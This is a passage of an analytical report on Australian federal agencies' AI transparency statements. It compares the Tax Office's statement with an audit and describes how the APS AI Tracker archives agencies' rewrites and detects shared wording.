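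Agencies' record under the older duty in freedom of information law is discouraging. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, for its report *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. Ten of the 23 did not mention automated decisions in the material they publish under the Act, according to MLex's *43% of Australian government agencies don't mention automated decision-making* (2026). IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reported that only 17% disclosed using such systems, and that for 74% the reviewers could not identify any use from public information. Some may have had nothing to disclose, since an agency can have the authority to automate decisions without using it. But none of the 23 had published a policy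 on the subject. The Privacy Act duty is at least set by statute and overseen by a regulator, unlike the transparency statements.

### Human review and shared systems

Agencies that deal with vulnerable people tend to say what they do not use AI for. Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, wrote that it does not use AI to process claims and that a human makes the final decision. The Department of Veterans' Affairs and the Administrative Review Tribunal also ruled out letting AI make decisions on its own.

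These commitments are worth having, but Pan and colleagues found that the statements generally lack detail on how human review works, including the procedure and how often staff intervene. The descriptions would fit both an official who examines every case and one who approves whatever appears on the screen. If a risk model flags a thousand people and staff overrule it twice, the review may be adding very little, or the model may be very accurate. Readers can't begin to judge which is true without knowing how often staff overrule the model and how they check its results.

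Small agencies often depend on a larger department's technology. The two departments that serve the Senate and the House of Representatives, for instance, rely on the Department of Parliamentary Services, and several independent health bodies use the health department's systems. This probably makes the small agencies more secure. But their statements often refer to the larger department's general policies, so a reader has to read both statements and may still not learn how the small agency itself uses AI.

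Workplace productivity is the most commonly reported use, and many agencies name Microsoft 365 Copilot. Readers can learn from this who supplies the tool, but not whether staff use it to tidy up emails or to summarise sensitive briefs for a minister. Pan and colleagues argue that the risk increasingly lies in those everyday choices.

The statements are more informative about which tools staff may use. The Department of Finance disclosed that it allows public versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, while Austrade had approved only Copilot. Weatherall and colleagues could notice this difference only because the agencies had published it, and they think it deserves further attention.

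### The Tax Office's statement and its audit

Readers can compare the ATO's statement with an outside account. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) released an audit of the ATO's use of AI in February 2025, the same month the ATO published its statement.

The statement is fairly good compared with the others. It classifies the ATO's AI use, lists eight short examples and describes three uses at more length. One is fraud detection on myID, the government's digital identity service. AI scores every account for the likelihood of identity theft, and investigators review the results and decide whether to suspend an account. The audit covers much of the same ground in a less flattering way:

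| Subject | ATO statement | ANAO audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | No number of models | 43 models built by the ATO in production on 14 May 2024 |
| Automation | No AI for "administrative action"; humans make decisions that adversely affect taxpayers | No fully automated decisions, but 13 models included fully automated actions |
| Monitoring | The ATO closely monitors benefits and unintended consequences | No evidence of structured and regular monitoring of models in production |
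| Ethics | The ATO only uses AI in ways that maintain ethical use of data | 74% of models had no completed data ethics assessment in August 2024 |

Most of the automated actions were mild. Eleven of the 13 models sent "nudge" messages, such as a prompt to check an unusual figure in a tax return, and the ATO described these in its statement. But seven models automatically selected cases for compliance action. The ATO disclosed only that its risk models identify possible non-compliance "for human review". It did not disclose that a model may have selected the case in the first place. It is debatable whether selecting a case is an administrative action, but ATO text saved in May 2026 no longer has the line denying that use.

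The auditors' evidence was at least six months older than the statement, so the ATO may have improved in between. It had agreed to all seven of the ANAO's recommendations, but it was not due to finish an organisation-wide system for monitoring its models until December 2026, so "closely monitor" was a generous description in February 2025.

The ATO also lacked a complete list of its own AI. In September 2024 it told the auditors that it had disclosed every use to them. The next month it told a parliamentary committee that it had also used AI to process 36 million documents, in work that began in 2016. An agency without a complete list can't reliably summarise its AI use for the public, even if it is willing to.

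The auditors examined only the ATO, and the 43 models they counted were all in production. Information Age wrongly reported the 43 as systems that the ATO "operates, or is developing", and wrongly wrote that the auditors had criticised the ATO more than they had 19 other agencies.

### Whether an overview is enough

The first critics responded within weeks of the deadline. Lizzie O'Shea, chair of the campaign group Digital Rights Watch, told Information Age in March 2025 that the Standard should cover the data that goes into AI models as well as the data they produce. Nicole Kelly, founder of the tax software company TaxTank, objected that taxpayers could not tell whether the ATO applied AI to the data it matches with other agencies and companies. Information Age noted that the Department of Home Affairs disclosed using AI to predict risks in visa programs but did not say whether it also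 used AI in the tools that prioritise its backlog of character-based migration decisions.

The DTA replied that it had only asked agencies for an overview. Lucy Poole, the official in charge of the Policy, said the statements would help build public trust and confidence.

Mallesons was much more positive. It named the ATO, Services Australia and the federal environment department as standouts and advised other agencies to copy their approach. The firm ends its review by offering to help draft statements, so it has a commercial interest in treating a well-written statement as the goal. Its praise also compares agencies only with each other, so the ATO's statement can be one of the best and still leave out most of what the auditors found.

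The academic teams reached different conclusions from similar material. Weatherall and colleagues found that many statements offer "less transparency than the public is entitled to expect". Pan and colleagues think the scheme does its main administrative job of showing who is responsible for AI and what limits an agency sets. They don't regard the lack of technical detail as a failure, but they warn that the statements cannot replace checks on individual systems.

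Weatherall and colleagues make the stronger case about what agencies should publish, because the DTA itself wants people to understand how AI may affect them, and a list of broad categories rarely explains that. But the ATO audit supports Pan and colleagues' view that publication has limits. Even a full list of the 43 models would not have shown that ethics assessments were missing. The auditors found that by examining the ATO's records.

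The ADM+S report recommends that agencies state separately whether the public interacts with their AI, whether it significantly affects the public, and whether any of it makes decisions without human intervention. Weatherall and colleagues also want statements to describe use cases and governance arrangements, and want a central list of use cases or systems to be created eventually. Their remaining recommendation differs between the summary and the conclusion. In the summary, they recommend that agencies list the laws and policies they considered. In the conclusion, they recommend that the DTA or another body check that each statement makes clear whether the agency uses AI, offers a way to contact any accountable official, and describes the uses in at least minimally informative terms.

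The DTA later split the joined clause in a way that matches the first two of the three questions, though it is unclear whether the report prompted the change. The DTA has not added the third question, and it dropped the item on legislation instead of expanding it.

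## Shared wording and later rewrites

The two academic teams each took a snapshot of the statements in 2025, so their results don't cover later changes. The DTA's central register doesn't keep old versions, but the APS AI Tracker, the archive that holds the Fair Work Ombudsman's revisions, does. Ben Swift of the Australian National University began the tracker on 11 November 2025 while in the audience at the launch of the government's AI plan for the Australian Public Service (APS), according to the tracker's *About this tracker*. Swift announced the project the same day in *Tracking APS AI Transparency Statements* (2025).

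### How the tracker works

Every day a program visits each agency's statement, saves a copy and checks it for changes. It stores the copies in Git, a system programmers use to track changes to code, so the old wording stays public even after an agency overwrites it. Swift (2025) points out in *APS AI Tracker* that without this record, an agency could soften a statement and leave no trace of the original.

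The tracker also looks for passages that appear in more than one statement, ignoring links, punctuation and capital letters. It separately checks for template phrases, which mostly come from the DTA. The originality score is the share of a statement's text, by length, that is neither shared with other agencies' statements nor taken from template wording.

An invented agency, the Office of Lighthouses, has a statement of 2,000 characters. It took 600 characters from the DTA, and another 400 match other agencies' statements. The other 1,000 are its own, so its originality score is 1,000 / 2,000, or 50%. If the 400 matching characters are the OECD's definition of AI, and the office replaces them with its own vaguer definition of the same length, the score rises to 70% even though the statement has become worse.

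The APS AI Tracker counts the OECD definition as shared wording. Its *Department of Industry, Science and Resources* page also counts the page title, which 11 other agencies use. The check for template phrases is broad too. On the *Department of Social Services* page, it seems to mark a whole table of the department's own deadlines as template language, probably because the table contains official terms such as "accountable officials". A low score can therefore mean that an agency copied its statement, or only that it used the standard vocabulary.

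APS AI Tracker's *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* reports that the tracker followed 126 agencies in June 2026. The tracker had statements from 112 of them and classed 11 as exempt and three as not yet published. It had recorded 436 changes and 175 groups of shared passages. The federal health department had the lowest originality score, 0%. A department would find it hard to describe its AI use without writing one original sentence, so the score may partly reflect the tracker's broad matching or an incomplete copy of the statement.

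Many of the 436 changes are trivial. By early June the tracker had counted 16 changes for Social Services, Veterans' Affairs and the Information Commissioner together. It later began separating "changes of substance" from cosmetic edits, and it now lists only four changes of substance for the same agencies and period.

### Why so many statements match the DTA's

The DTA published its own full statement on 4 December 2024, according to the update log in APS AI Tracker's *Digital Transformation Agency*. Other agencies had another twelve weeks to publish theirs. Because the DTA had written the rules, its statement was a very safe model for agencies with little to report. Swift found that many agencies adopted it almost wholesale.

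The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's bills, begins its statement by saying it is "trialling the adoption of" AI as part of a government commitment. The DTA once began its own account of AI adoption with the same phrase, but has since changed it to "adopting". The Office of Parliamentary Counsel kept the older wording when it reviewed its statement in May 2026, though it may still be running trials.

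An agency that copies the DTA may also copy its mistakes. The DTA lists workplace productivity as a domain, although it is a usage pattern under the DTA's own classification. The DTA also answers the old question about the public by repeating the clause in the negative, as Treasury did.

Some passages match because agencies also borrow from the Policy and the Standard. In APS AI Tracker's *Defence and Veterans' Service Commission*, one passage marked as template language describes transparency as critical to public trust and an important aim of the Policy. The Digital Transformation Agency used nearly the same sentence in an earlier version of the Standard. Two agencies that drew on that sentence would have matching passages even if neither had read the other's statement.

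The tracker therefore doesn't claim to know who copied whom. APS AI Tracker's *Reading the data* sorts the 175 groups by how much is known about their order:

- In 81 groups, the tracker saw the first agency add the passage after tracking began, and others followed.
- In 53, the first agency already had the passage on day one and others adopted it later.
- In 41, several agencies share the earliest date.

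Even in the 81 groups, the first agency observed may not have written the passage. It could have taken the wording from an internal draft or from an agency outside the tracker's list. For example, on 21 April 2026 APS AI Tracker's *Commonwealth Grants Commission* recorded a promise to appoint a Chief AI Officer by July "to lead AI transformation". APS AI Tracker's *Geoscience Australia* recorded what looks like the same promise on 15 May. Geoscience Australia may have copied the commission, but both were responding to the same public service plan and could have worked from the same guidance.

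### What five agencies changed

The duty to review statements has produced real updates, but agencies have also used them to remove commitments.

The Department of Social Services improved its statement the most. In August 2025 it wrote only that it was exploring AI through two initiatives. The next version, dated 22 January 2026, is more than twice as long. It names four tools, including the transcription service Otter AI, and lists ten kinds of staff work. A table covers eight requirements of the Policy, five of which the department marked as "in development", each with a due date. Three of those five have identical comments, so the table is more useful for checking deadlines than progress.

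APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* lists later revisions to the statement, which added the transcription of phone calls in July and, in September, a tool for the National Redress Scheme, which compensates survivors of institutional child sexual abuse. The tool converts scanned and handwritten applications into text, which staff check against the original before any decision. The department dropped a promise to set performance indicators for every AI use, but the statement is still far more informative than it was in 2025.

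The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner previously denied using AI but later reported several uses. Its old statement, saved in APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*, ruled out AI in all "regulatory, operational, or administrative functions". On 23 October 2026, the tracker recorded a rewrite that reports AI use in corporate work, service delivery, advice to the public and case management. The office also reports trials of tools to identify regulatory risk, and rules out AI for statutory or administrative decisions.

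This version is much more informative, but the OAIC left the date of the last update as "XXXXX". The change may also be older than the record. In what seems to be an earlier copy of the page, the OAIC already reported using AI for administrative and business processes.

The Department of Education first removed detail from its transparency statement, then added much more. The statement had promised that people contacting the department would not interact with a chatbot or similar AI agent. On 14 April 2026, APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education* recorded the removal of that promise and of the department's examples of AI use. On 7 October it recorded a much fuller version, which names the department's AI tools and discloses that AI supports decisions and recruitment. The department now states that it operates no AI service that deals directly with the public, but unlike the earlier promise,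 this statement covers only the present.

The Department of Veterans' Affairs deleted its commitment to review its AI transparency statement annually or after significant changes. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs* has both versions, and the later one, dated 9 February 2026, adds a "Review and Contact" section that contains no promise to review. The deletion had little practical effect, since the Standard still requires an annual review and the department revised its statement four more times by the end of October. In the latest version, the department promises updates as it introduces more AI but does not promise annual updates.

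The same rewrite disclosed that software interprets what veterans write in their claims, while staff remain responsible for decisions. By October the department had ruled out using AI to make decisions at all, where it had previously ruled this out only "without appropriate human oversight". But the APS AI Tracker recorded the removal of an assurance that claims-support tools on GovAI, the government's shared AI platform, would not use veterans' personal data. The department had moved its GovAI tools from trial to regular use. Veterans now learn more about the tools but less about what happens to their data, which is a worse loss than the removal of the review sentence.

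The Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission missed its own deadline for updating its statement. In a version recorded in March 2026, it promised to update the statement by 15 June to reflect its AI adoption strategy. That date was also the Policy's deadline for settling a strategic position. APS AI Tracker's *Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission* recorded the new version on 28 September but gives its stated date as 16 July, so the update was probably about a month late rather than three.

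The new version has more detail on governance, including a way to suspend AI tools when problems arise, but less on the public. The commission used to state that its AI did not affect the public, and now states only that the public does not currently interact with it directly. The narrower claim may be more accurate, since the older one was hard to reconcile with the commission's use of regulatory risk models. The commission still does not state whether those models affect people in aged care.

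Two other agencies narrowed their commitments in a similar way. The electoral commission used to rule out AI in any interaction with the public. Since August 2026 it has ruled out only AI that independently makes decisions or gives authoritative advice there, according to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Electoral Commission*. The media regulator had committed not to plan AI for public-facing services, but now says that it does not "currently" deploy any, a change the APS AI Tracker recorded in June. These agencies may be preparing to introduce chatbots, or they may just be answering the Standard's question, which is about current use.

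### Chief AI Officers and use case registers

Many of the 2026 rewrites mention a Chief AI Officer and an internal use case register. The public service AI plan calls for agencies to appoint the officer, and version 2.0 of the Policy requires the register. The Standard doesn't require statements to mention either, although the register fits in the compliance overview that the Digital Transformation Agency asks for.

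The corporate regulator is the clearest case, having reviewed its statement on 27 February 2026 expressly to reflect the new Policy. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission* shows that it added a Chief AI Officer, a register and mandatory training. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Digital Health Agency* records only one change in October, a new section on the Chief AI Officer.

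The public learns fairly little from these additions. A Chief AI Officer's job is mostly to promote AI within the agency. At the Department of Education, for instance, it includes leading adoption and sponsoring "high-value" uses. People would learn more from a register, but an agency can report having one without publishing any entries.

Some agencies also removed required content while adding optional content. Geoscience Australia removed its contact point for AI enquiries in the rewrite that promised a Chief AI Officer. The Commonwealth Grants Commission removed its contact point when it confirmed that its Chief AI Officer was in place. The Standard requires contact details, which are probably more useful than an executive's name to someone worried about an agency's AI.

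### Gaps in the record

The tracker has no data from before 11 November 2025, so it can't show how statements changed in the first nine months after the deadline, when agencies did most of their borrowing. Collection can also fail when an agency redesigns its site or blocks automated visitors, and extracting text from PDFs can create changes that no agency made.

The date of a recorded change can be well after publication. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Home Affairs* and APS AI Tracker's *Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet* have two of the longest gaps:

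| Agency | Date on the statement | Date recorded | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social Services | 22 January 2026 | 26 February 2026 | 35 days |
| Veterans' Affairs | 9 February 2026 | 26 February 2026 | 17 days |
| Home Affairs | March 2026 | 28 August 2026 | At least 150 days |
| Prime Minister and Cabinet | 1 May 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 125 days |
| Aged Care Commission | 16 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 74 days |
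| Social Services | 9 September 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 1 day |

Agencies may cause part of the gap by dating statements before putting them online. But the tracker saved the February revisions from Social Services, Veterans' Affairs and the electoral commission in a single batch, which suggests that daily collection had stopped for a while. Home Affairs replaced a PDF with a new version, so the tracker may have kept checking the old file. These delays weaken the evidence on shared wording, since an agency can seem to have adopted wording after others only because the tracker collected its statement late.

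Versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, write the summaries of what changed. The summaries are useful for finding revisions but can miss changes. The recorded text shows that Social Services, like Veterans' Affairs, deleted its promise of an annual review in early 2026, but the summary of that revision omits the deletion. The tracker's September page still lists the promise among the department's commitments, but that list is probably out of date because it also includes the performance indicators that the department dropped in July.
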